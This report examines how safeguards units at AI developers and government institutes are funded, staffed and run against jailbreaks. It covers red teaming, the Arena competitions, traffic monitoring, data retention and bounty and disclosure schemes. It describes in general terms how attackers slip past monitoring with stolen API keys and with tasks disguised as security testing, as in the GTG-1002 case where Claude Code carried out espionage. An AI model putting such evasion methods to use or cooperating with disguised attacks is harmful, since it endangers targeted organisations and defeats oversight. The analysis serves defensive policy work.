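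The American centre has had much less money, and for shorter periods. Congress gave it $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. It also has a $10 million loan spread over two years, which Transformer includes in its estimate of about $15 million for the centre's 2026 funding. On that estimate, the UK institute has almost six times as much money. Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts the difference at about eight times.

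A bill before Congress would write the centre into law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, believes the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount, explaining that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre needs, according to FedScoop. House budget rules also limited the bill to $20 million. Permanent legal status may help the centre more than the extra $10 million, because experienced people are more likely to leave their jobs for an organisation they expect to survive the next election.

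An outside unit may also accept help from the companies it tests. Anthropic has promised the US government a "significant" allocation of computing power for testing and research, and technical staff to work beside government evaluators. Both are useful, since testing a large model thoroughly is expensive and the company's engineers know where its weaknesses are likely to be. But a unit should be able to pay for its essential tests without this help. Otherwise a company could weaken the testing by giving less, without openly refusing anything.

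Company teams depend on their employer's annual budget and priorities, so they can grow or shrink faster than a government institute as managers' concerns change. To judge how committed a company is, an outsider would need to know how many permanent safeguards posts it has between launches, but companies tend to leave this number out when they announce extra staff.

### Nights, weekends and launches

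A unit that works from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 128 of the 168 hours in a week. If reports arrive evenly around the clock, a report waits on average about 15 hours before anybody reads it, and one that arrives on Friday evening waits until Monday. The hypothetical unit that faced four new jailbreaks a month had about nine hours to close each one, so if it worked only office hours, the average wait alone would exceed that target before anyone started on a repair.

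Continuous cover is expensive for a small team. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, or about five after allowing for leave, illness and training, which is a sixth of a unit of 30. A company with offices on several continents can pass the work between time zones so that few people have to work at night. An on-call rota, in which staff sleep at home and answer alerts, is cheaper, but responses are slower and the same few experts may be woken too often.

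Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day. For the most severe class of jailbreak, it promised to begin preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Someone on the night shift therefore needs the skill to confirm a jailbreak's severity and the authority to restrict the model. If the shift can only forward the report to a manager who is asleep, the response will have to wait until morning.

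Launches create a different problem because a lot of work arrives at once. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by transferring people from other teams. It doesn't give the size of the team or say how many of the transferred staff stayed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger reassignment, which had begun that spring. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and stopped developing most new product features. Much of this work protected Anthropic's own systems, so the 150 engineers shouldn't be counted as jailbreak staff.

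Borrowed engineers can build tools or test a repair against known attacks within days, but they probably can't judge whether an odd answer about a pathogen is dangerous. The specialists who could teach them are busiest at that time. Permanent staff cost money in quiet months, but they remember earlier jailbreaks and are still there after the launch. Most outside attackers can't start work on a model until the company releases it, so a temporary team that breaks up on launch day leaves before most of them begin.

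A unit would probably use temporary staff better by keeping enough permanent people for an ordinary busy month and training a reserve of people who work elsewhere in the company. They might spend a week with the unit every few months, so that they already know its tools when the unit needs them for a launch or a serious jailbreak.

A company can also reduce the amount of new work. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes for roughly a month to its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on. Engineers had been producing new environments faster than the company could check them. During the freeze, staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only after fixing them. The freeze was quality control for training. A safeguards unit with enough authority could similarly pause product releases when its backlog gets too long, but an outside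 institute can't delay new models.

The British government is adding a separate body for emergencies. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Its remit is different from countering jailbreaks, but in both areas a separate emergency body lets testers keep testing during a crisis. However, the two bodies will compete for the same few experts.

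### How units decay

A unit can keep its name and its office long after it has lost the ability to do its work. Five causes are common enough to watch for:

| Cause | How it shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed staff return to their old teams | The backlog grows in the weeks after a launch | Conditions that a team must meet before people leave, and a trained reserve |
| Industry pays more | Posts stay empty, and only one person knows how to run an important test | Secondments with overlapping terms, special pay for scarce skills, grants |
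| Funding lasts only a year | Managers offer short contracts and put off buying computing time | Budgets for several years, and legal status |
| A government or company changes the mandate | Directors leave, reports stop, and teams get new tasks | A mandate in law, with a duty to publish |
| The unit loses access | Tests happen after release or not at all | Fixed terms of access in writing |

When borrowed staff return to their old teams, a unit can lose a larger share of its spare capacity than of its staff. If four jailbreaks arrive each month and the unit can repair eight with borrowed help but only four without it, it has no spare capacity once the borrowed staff leave, and the backlog tends to keep growing. Anthropic sensibly guarded against this in its spring reassignment by setting strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them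 by early summer. A fixed return date would have been easier to plan around, but people would have left even if their work was unfinished.

A change of mandate can help work on jailbreaks as well as harm it. The UK institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. When the government renamed it, its focus moved from reliable and ethical AI towards security and crime, according to Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, and it got a new team for criminal misuse. This probably helped the people who study jailbreaks, at the expense of colleagues with other interests, but it also showed how easily a minister can redirect an institute.

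The American centre shows more of the warning signs. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed from its website a section about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. The centre was still testing models in July and still had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. But without publications, neither Congress nor the public can easily tell whether it is getting better or worse.

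Losing access to models can quickly stop the work of even a well-staffed and well-funded unit. UK AISI relies on companies' permission to test models before release. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, and told it that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

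The institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the five new models discussed in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, before its release. On 12 October the British government announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models early. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that testing had resumed, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

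Fixed terms of access would make such interruptions less likely. An agreement could specify which models a company must provide, how many days before release, which safeguards it must switch off for testing, and what the institute may publish. Anthropic has promised the US government part of this. It will give designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. But the promise is voluntary and doesn't specify how early.

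An agreement with a company would not have been enough in September, because the request to withhold the models came from the company's own government. Britain would also need an agreement with the US government. Without either agreement, an institute can still test a model after release through an ordinary customer account, but it can't start before attackers do. This would not have been possible with Mythos 5.1, which only approved partners could use.

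## Finding attacks with red teams and monitoring

A unit uses red teams and monitors live traffic to search for jailbreaks. Red teams can start before release and find a weakness before anyone exploits it, but they have to guess what attackers will try. Once people are using the model, monitoring shows what attackers really do.

### Who attacks the model, and with what access

Units draw on four groups of testers, who differ mainly in how much of the system they can see.

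| Who attacks | What they are best at | Access they need | When to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Testing early and often | Everything, including unfinished safeguards | From early in development, and after every safeguard change |
| Contracted specialists | Judging whether an answer would help someone do harm | The model and the developer's rules, sometimes without safeguards | Before release, and when the model gains a new ability |
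| Government testers | National-security threats, and long searches for complex attacks | Unprotected models, prototype safeguards, classifier scores | Before and after release |
| Open competition | Trying many different approaches | An ordinary chat window | Once the safeguards are nearly final, and after release |

An internal team can start first because it doesn't have to wait for a contract or a finished product. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023) describes an early example. After Microsoft learned of OpenAI's GPT-4 in October 2022, more than 20 specialists from across the company attacked the raw model, which had no Microsoft safeguards. A follow-up exercise tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product built on it. Testing the product shows how hard it is to get past all the safeguards, and testing the raw model shows what somebody who did so could gain.

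Internal testers tend to share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the safeguards, and few know enough virology or industrial chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from one that sounds right but is wrong. Developers therefore bring in outside specialists. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists in-depth tests with external experts on particular policy topics, as well as evaluations by METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do.

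Government testers bring expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. Anthropic reports that the British and American institutes found more sophisticated weaknesses when it gave them deeper access. The institutes received models with no safeguards, some safeguards and full safeguards, so that they could develop an attack in stages. They also received prototypes of new safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, the exact requests the company prohibits, and the classifier's scores. One universal jailbreak they found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching that exploit.

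Testers who can see scores can tell whether a blocked attempt came close, while an ordinary attacker learns only that it failed. These testers should therefore find more weaknesses in the same number of hours, but the time they take will understate how long an outsider would need.

Testers have to guard this access because criminals want it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that broke into an AI vendor's evaluation system and stole its keys to several companies' models. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It wanted an unreleased Claude model but failed to get one. A tester with an unprotected model would be an even more attractive target.

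Only the internal team can realistically test after every safeguard change, because a developer may update its classifiers more often than outside testers can assemble. Instead of repeating the whole programme each time, the team can replay a stored list of old attacks, which takes little labour, and spend a few hours trying new attacks on the changed part, which should catch the most obvious new holes. Replacing a classifier or giving the model a new tool probably justifies bringing the outside testers back.

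Testers also have to divide their time between subjects. On one model, Davies and his team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break those against other harmful requests. A developer may have good reasons to protect biology most heavily, but a red team that tested only biology would report much stronger safeguards than most people who misuse the model will face.

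### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, pays members of the public to break them on a platform called the Arena. The first competition, in September and October 2024, had 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 challenges, 147 models, 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, a page advertising the service, reports a crowd of more than 23,000 people.

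Competition participants don't know which company's model they are attacking. Their attacks include jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI agent working for someone else. Developers use the results to test their models. NIST says its AI centre receives data on attack strategies from one of the competitions.

In a twelve-day challenge in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. A competition is therefore partly a way to find the minority who are good at this, and a unit could then hire them or invite them to private tests. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a $300,000 challenge announced in October 2026 as a search for the next generation of red-teamers.

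The number of breaks greatly overstates the number of different jailbreaks. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reported that 15% to 50% of Arena attacks also worked on other models, so a participant can use one good technique many times. Break rates from different challenges are also hard to compare. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* describes a spring 2025 challenge that produced about 62,000 breaches in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The models and tasks have changed since then, so the lower rate in 2026 isn't evidence that safeguards improved.

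The crowd's main advantage is variety. Thousands of people with different languages and habits will try attacks that a team of twenty would not think of. But they attack the behaviours the organisers chose, usually without access to classifier scores or an unprotected model. Prizes reward attacks that work within a couple of weeks, so a competition is unlikely to produce something like UK AISI's automated attack, which took months to develop. Anthropic similarly concluded that its public bounty programmes bring in many varied reports, but that specialists find the subtler weaknesses.

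A developer also learns little about monitoring from a competition, because Gray Swan invites the attacks and participants have no reason to hide. Although Gray Swan advertises continuous operation, it held 19 challenges in 27 months, or about one every six weeks. A developer that changes its safeguards between challenges still needs its own testers.

### What monitoring looks for

Davies (2025), in *Safeguards in 2025+*, argued that preventing jailbreaks for ever would probably be too hard. He thought that developers had a better chance of making it difficult for someone who had found a jailbreak to keep using it. To do that, they have to notice the misuse, and they can look for it at four levels:

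- **Single requests.** A classifier can block an exchange immediately, but it will miss a harmful task that looks legitimate on its own.
- **One account over time.** Software counts flags and refusals and looks for unusual volume or hours of activity. This catches people who keep trying.
- **Several accounts together.** Investigators look for accounts that may belong to the same group, for example because they share payment details or send nearly identical requests.
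- **Stored data.** When the unit learns of a new jailbreak, it can search past traffic for anyone who used it earlier. This is one of the few ways to estimate how long a jailbreak was open before anyone noticed.

Failed attempts are useful evidence because attackers produce so many of them. In the Arena's November challenge, about 35 messages failed for each one that worked. At that rate, an attacker would send about 350 failed messages to get ten forbidden answers.

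Ordinary customers trigger very few flags. Suppose a customer triggers the classifier on 0.05% of requests, the rate Cunningham and colleagues reported for all traffic on their system. The customer would average 0.5 flags per 1,000 requests. If flags came independently, the chance of ten or more in 1,000 requests would be less than one in a billion.

But flags on the same account aren't independent. A toxicologist might trigger ten in a morning because her work resembles what the classifier looks for. When an account gets a run of flags, it is therefore better to have a person review it than to close it automatically. The reviewer can check whether the user keeps rewording the same forbidden request after each refusal. A toxicologist is more likely to complain or move on to her next question.

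This method works less well when attackers spread their attempts across many accounts or use someone else's. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacker rotated the keys and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. In another case, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. To catch this, a unit has to compare an account's behaviour with its past behaviour. Closing the account also cuts off an innocent customer.

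### Why Anthropic began keeping business customers' data

A developer can't link accounts or search old traffic if it has deleted the data. Many of Anthropic's business customers had "zero data retention" contracts, under which it didn't store their prompts or Claude's answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring these customers to let it keep both for 30 days.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of what the company hoped to detect this way: attackers who send hundreds of variations of one prompt, and long spying or extortion campaigns. The rule changed nothing for consumers because the company already stored their conversations.

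By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag. Anthropic logs each access, and the reviewers cannot alter the log. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

These rules protect customers against casual snooping, but thieves might still steal the stored copy, or a court might demand it. Some customers must also by law restrict who sees privileged documents or drug-safety reports, however careful the reviewers are.

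The rule also hurt Anthropic's goodwill with customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that it overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers couldn't opt out. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers", but defended it as necessary for researching jailbreaks and limiting their damage.

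Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company offered in September 2026. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, without requiring anyone at Anthropic to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers now have to provide their own staff to handle the alerts.

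OpenAI was testing a different system that would send the company a narrowly defined warning without revealing the prompts or answers that triggered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Sending warnings to the customer should work well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but badly if the customer is the attacker. Even with an honest customer, Anthropic's analysts may not see the exchange they need to fix a new jailbreak unless the customer shares it. Anthropic therefore has to choose carefully which customers can use this arrangement.

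In November 2026, Anthropic still retained data for 30 days by default, even for the new Fable 5.2, as its *Covered Models* shows. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore makes the change sound more complete than it was. Eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention while they waited for the new system. Anthropic's classifiers still screened their traffic in real time, and the company could withdraw the exemption in response to misuse.

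### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign through monitoring in 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

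The operators passed the campaign off as legitimate security testing, and each task looked harmless on its own. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations a second, faster than a person could type them.

Anthropic's threat-intelligence team then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It used Claude to help analyse the data, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Banning accounts immediately can alert a group before investigators have found its other accounts, but waiting would have let an active attacker keep using Claude.

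By the time Anthropic responded, the group had broken into the systems of a handful of its targets. At one technology company, it had used Claude to extract data from databases and sort it by intelligence value. There was also evidence that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Anthropic could stop the attackers from using Claude, but the victims had to remove the attackers from their own systems.

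The ten days cover only the investigation. Anthropic doesn't say when the group first got Claude to cooperate, so the exposure time is unknown. Anthropic is also the only source for the account, which makes it hard to judge how good the monitoring was. Still, the case shows that monitoring can stop a campaign that has already got past a model's refusals. Anthropic later improved its cyber classifiers and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

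Counting suspicious techniques would not have singled out GTG-1002. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. The median account used Claude for 16 known attack techniques. GTG-1002 used it for 30, about as many as dozens of accounts that the company rated as medium risk, and some low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because its software linked the techniques into an attack that ran largely by itself. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't show how undetected accounts behave.

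### When nobody finds anything

A red team may find nothing because it tried only known techniques. Zou warns that tests with a fixed list of attacks create a "false sense of security". Such tests are still worth running, but only as a minimum standard. Davies's team broke one model with a known public attack, and the developer could have found that weakness with little effort.

Even a long search can miss a different kind of attack. According to UK AISI, human testers had completely succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers only once in more than 3,700 hours before the institute's automated attack beat them. More hours of the same testing might not have revealed the problem, so a unit would probably learn more by spending part of its budget on new methods and new people.

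Testing that stops at launch has the same limits as any single test. Government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers after the company had deployed them. In launch tests, teams attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic still said that somebody would probably find one eventually.

Monitoring that detects no misuse is even harder to interpret. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. Strong safeguards may be the reason, but attackers may also have preferred models that were easier to misuse, or found a jailbreak that neither the classifiers nor the analysts noticed.

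A unit can roughly estimate how many attacks it misses by testing its own analysts. Red-teamers could run staged misuse campaigns from ordinary accounts without telling the analysts. If the analysts caught 12 of 20 staged campaigns, and also caught 12 real ones in the same period, the unit could estimate that there were about 20 real campaigns, eight of them unnoticed. This assumes that real campaigns are as easy to spot as staged ones. Skilled attackers are probably harder to spot, so the true number could well be higher.

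## Taking reports from outside researchers

Academics, hobbyists and customers sometimes find jailbreaks that a unit's own testers and analysts have missed. Whether they tell the developer depends on how easy reporting is and what they risk by doing it. When Anthropic began testing payments for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic and OpenAI now run several reporting channels between them, with very different terms.

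### What a reporter needs

A reporting channel needs a public address that people can find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that many AI researchers had never heard of the ones run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three e-mail addresses for different kinds of problem, so someone reporting a flaw may pick the wrong one. Many jailbreaks end up on social media instead.

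A long form can also put people off reporting. The forms that Longpre and colleagues examined had between seven and 53 fields. Short forms probably bring in more reports, but most forms don't ask for details that staff need to reproduce a jailbreak, such as the version of the model and whether the reporter used it through the company's website or inside another firm's product. If staff have to write back for those details, the jailbreak keeps working for longer.

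Reporters also need an acknowledgement from a person who has read the report. They can't tell from an automatic reply whether to wait or try someone else. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days, which would be slow for a jailbreak already circulating in public.

Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy, so reporting a jailbreak often means admitting to a breach. Companies can reduce the legal risk to researchers with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who act in good faith. Anthropic offers one for software flaws. To qualify, researchers must, among other things, exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and not demand payment as a condition of reporting it. Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith, and the programme excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic gives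 a separate e-mail address for reporting those, but doesn't make clear whether the safe harbour applies.

Even a clear safe harbour can't bind prosecutors, and a company that promises not to sue may still close the researcher's account. Images of child sexual abuse are a special problem because possessing them, even as evidence, can be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few systems warn reporters about this. A reporting channel should tell people not to send such material and direct them to the proper authority.

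The company should also publish how it grades reports. It can keep its test questions secret and still explain how many of them an attack must get the model to answer, in how much detail and how reliably.

A deadline for repair matters most when the reporter has agreed to stay silent until the company gives permission to publish. Anthropic's policy for software flaws supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it. The company is stricter when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of publishing details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch is released.

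### The channels in late 2026

| Channel | Who can report | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000, less for partial success | Restricted by a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
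| Anthropic's e-mail address for jailbreaks | Anyone | None promised | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Jailbreaks excluded from their vulnerability programmes | None | No terms for jailbreaks |

Under their current terms, the two bug bounties cover only biology, though critics often describe them as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer a set of harmful biological questions, which Anthropic shows only to people it has accepted. An earlier round, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, paid up to $25,000 and covered all four kinds of weapon. OpenAI (2026) made its biology programme permanent in July. A researcher who got one of these companies' models to explain how to make a chemical weapon would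 therefore probably earn nothing from either bounty.

OpenAI's wider safety bounty, a public programme launched in March, excludes jailbreaks, although the company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI doubled its biological reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July, but it pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for the worst flaws in its software, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The $50,000 is also less generous than it sounds, because most participants win nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the full reward only to the first person to get answers to all five test questions with a single prompt, without triggering moderation. If 20 people each spent 100 hours on such a challenge and one of them won $50,000, they would earn an average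 of $25 an hour. Specialists in biology and AI can earn more than that elsewhere, so OpenAI relies partly on their curiosity or public spirit.

Anthropic's cyber programme, which it set up after restoring access to Fable 5, works differently. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the non-profit MATS Research, and Gleave reported in August 2026 that anyone could submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and could tell other affected developers about the jailbreak. They also said that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Longpre and colleagues describe Google's rules slightly more favourably, saying that it accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about harmful content to other channels. A jailbreak that produces weapons advice would presumably count as a content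 problem.

### The case that disclosure is broken

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find dangerous jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them. Many developers have no suitable channel, the paid programmes require lasting confidentiality, and companies grade the reports themselves although they have reason to play them down.

In their most striking example, Barton-Cooper himself found a universal jailbreak for xAI's model in October 2025 and sent it to the company's e-mail address for safety problems. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

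This account of one case comes from the person who sent the report, and xAI may have read it and fixed the weakness without telling him. But someone who reports a weakness and hears nothing back has no way to know that, and will find it harder to justify keeping quiet about it.

The researchers also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why the content is illegal in their country. Neither has a place to describe how the user got the answer, which a safeguards team would need to know to fix the problem.

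Both authors could benefit from the changes they propose. Barton-Cooper attacks models himself, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, could get work from a system that pays outside specialists to check reports. But FAR.AI also tests models for developers, including OpenAI, so Gleave has something to lose by criticising them. Most of their factual claims concern published terms, which readers can check.

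Those terms show that the essay overstates parts of its case. It says that a researcher outside the bounty programmes cannot report a weapons jailbreak directly to a developer, but Anthropic has both its e-mail address and a public form for biological jailbreaks. The essay also asks for programmes that run all year, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological bounties already did by August. Its criticism of secrecy and private grading is better supported.

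Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. A company that records a warning and doesn't act on it creates evidence that a victim could later use to prove negligence. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after public criticism. The testimony shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report because of it. From outside, it would be hard to tell whether a company was avoiding liability or its team was too overworked to respond.

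### Does secrecy protect the public?

A non-disclosure agreement stops participants from publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can block it. This is a strong argument for such agreements when the jailbreak could reveal how to make biological weapons, since blocking it later doesn't remove information that people already have.

The same restriction is harder to defend after the company has fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Some caution is reasonable because a small change of wording may revive an old jailbreak, and the original may still work on another company's model. These risks justify keeping the exact prompts and harmful answers secret, but not hiding that somebody found a universal jailbreak, how serious it was or how long the company took to fix it.

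Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept most of this. Under their proposal, agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed delay. They could also warn governments and other affected developers immediately. The disagreement is therefore about whether a company should control the general description, and whom a researcher may warn in private.

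The current bounty terms do most harm by discouraging private warnings. They don't clearly allow a participant to tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers conventional security research, encourages researchers to work with other AI organisations. Anthropic could easily extend that permission to its biological bounty, since another developer's safeguards team is unlikely to use the information to build a weapon.

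The terms are also hard to justify when a company rejects a report. Anthropic, for example, bars participants from publishing findings it considers too minor to reward. Secrecy protects nobody if the finding really is minor, and if it is dangerous, the company has probably graded it wrongly. Letting reporters appeal to an independent expert would help, as would letting them publish a general description of a rejected finding.

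Secrecy agreements bind only the people who sign them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite comments on the forum Hacker News from people who disliked the terms of the GPT-5.5 bounty, including one who worked in the area but hesitated to sign. These few comments don't show how many skilled researchers stay away, but a company loses a lot if even one of them publishes a jailbreak because the only paid channel required permanent secrecy.

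### Google's objection

Google opposes disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI used to make a similar argument. It excluded jailbreaks from its earlier bounty rules on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, on the grounds that they were not separate bugs that engineers could fix directly, and asked people to report them through another form.

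Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. There is some evidence for both sides. Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks of the order on Fable 5, but an earlier universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards, which is closer to what Google has in mind.

Google's argument is a good reason not to promise every reporter a repair within 30 days, but a company should still have a channel for reports, because it can't start long-term work on a weakness it hasn't heard about. While that work continues, the company can watch its traffic for the reported method and close the accounts of people who use it to cause harm.

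The objection is stronger against paying for every jailbreak. Bounties require a way to count findings, and one technique can produce thousands of successful prompts. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a software flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. Staff would find it much harder to apply that rule to jailbreaks, because they often can't identify the cause. Limiting payment to universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects, as both companies do, keeps the number of claims manageable, and an unpaid channel can accept reports of other jailbreaks.

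OpenAI once excluded jailbreaks but now has a permanent bounty for one kind, although it still keeps them out of its public programme. This suggests that Google could also change course.

### How CERT/CC handles software flaws

Software companies and researchers once had similar arguments. The compromise they reached was coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated such reports since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay together describe a procedure with four steps:

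1. A researcher reports a flaw to CERT/CC, which now uses an online platform called VINCE.
2. Experts review the report and look for other products with the same weakness. The person who found it may know only one of them.
3. CERT/CC tells the affected companies privately and helps them to arrange repairs. An embargo, a period in which everyone involved keeps the details secret, gives them time to do so.
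4. After the repairs, CERT/CC publishes an advisory. It can also give the flaw a CVE number, a standard label that lets everybody refer to the same problem.

No single company can suppress the finding indefinitely, so CERT/CC's influence comes largely from the prospect of publication, which gives a slow company a reason to finish its repair.

Software bug bounties imposed non-disclosure agreements before AI companies did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who have documented how these agreements are weakening the compromise even in software.

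### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for AI, a clearinghouse that takes in reports of jailbreaks, grades them and passes them to everyone affected. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had earlier proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass on standardised reports, along with legal protection for responsible researchers. The newer proposal gives the clearinghouse four functions:

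- It would take in reports all year, after checking who the reporters are.
- It would grade every report on one published scale, with outside specialists to judge whether the answers were really dangerous.
- It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a repair, and help developers share their remedies.
- After the embargo it would help researchers publish and get credit, pay them from a fund that the developers financed, and publish figures on how many jailbreaks it had received, how serious they were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

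Publishing repair times would probably do more to change companies' behaviour than the organisation's other functions. At present only the developer knows how long a repair took. If one company's median repair time were five days and another's sixty, customers and legislators could ask why.

With a clearinghouse, grading and payment would also no longer depend on the company whose model had failed. Developers would still supply the money, which would give them some influence, but no single company could end the scheme by cutting its own budget. If a developer refused to join, the clearinghouse could do little more than forward reports to it and publish any failure to respond.

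The main danger is that the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models at once, making it an obvious target for thieves. Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. If ten organisations receive a report and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. A clearinghouse could reduce the risk by first sending each developer a short warning and a way to test its own model, then releasing the full prompt only to developers whose models are vulnerable.

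### FLARE-AI

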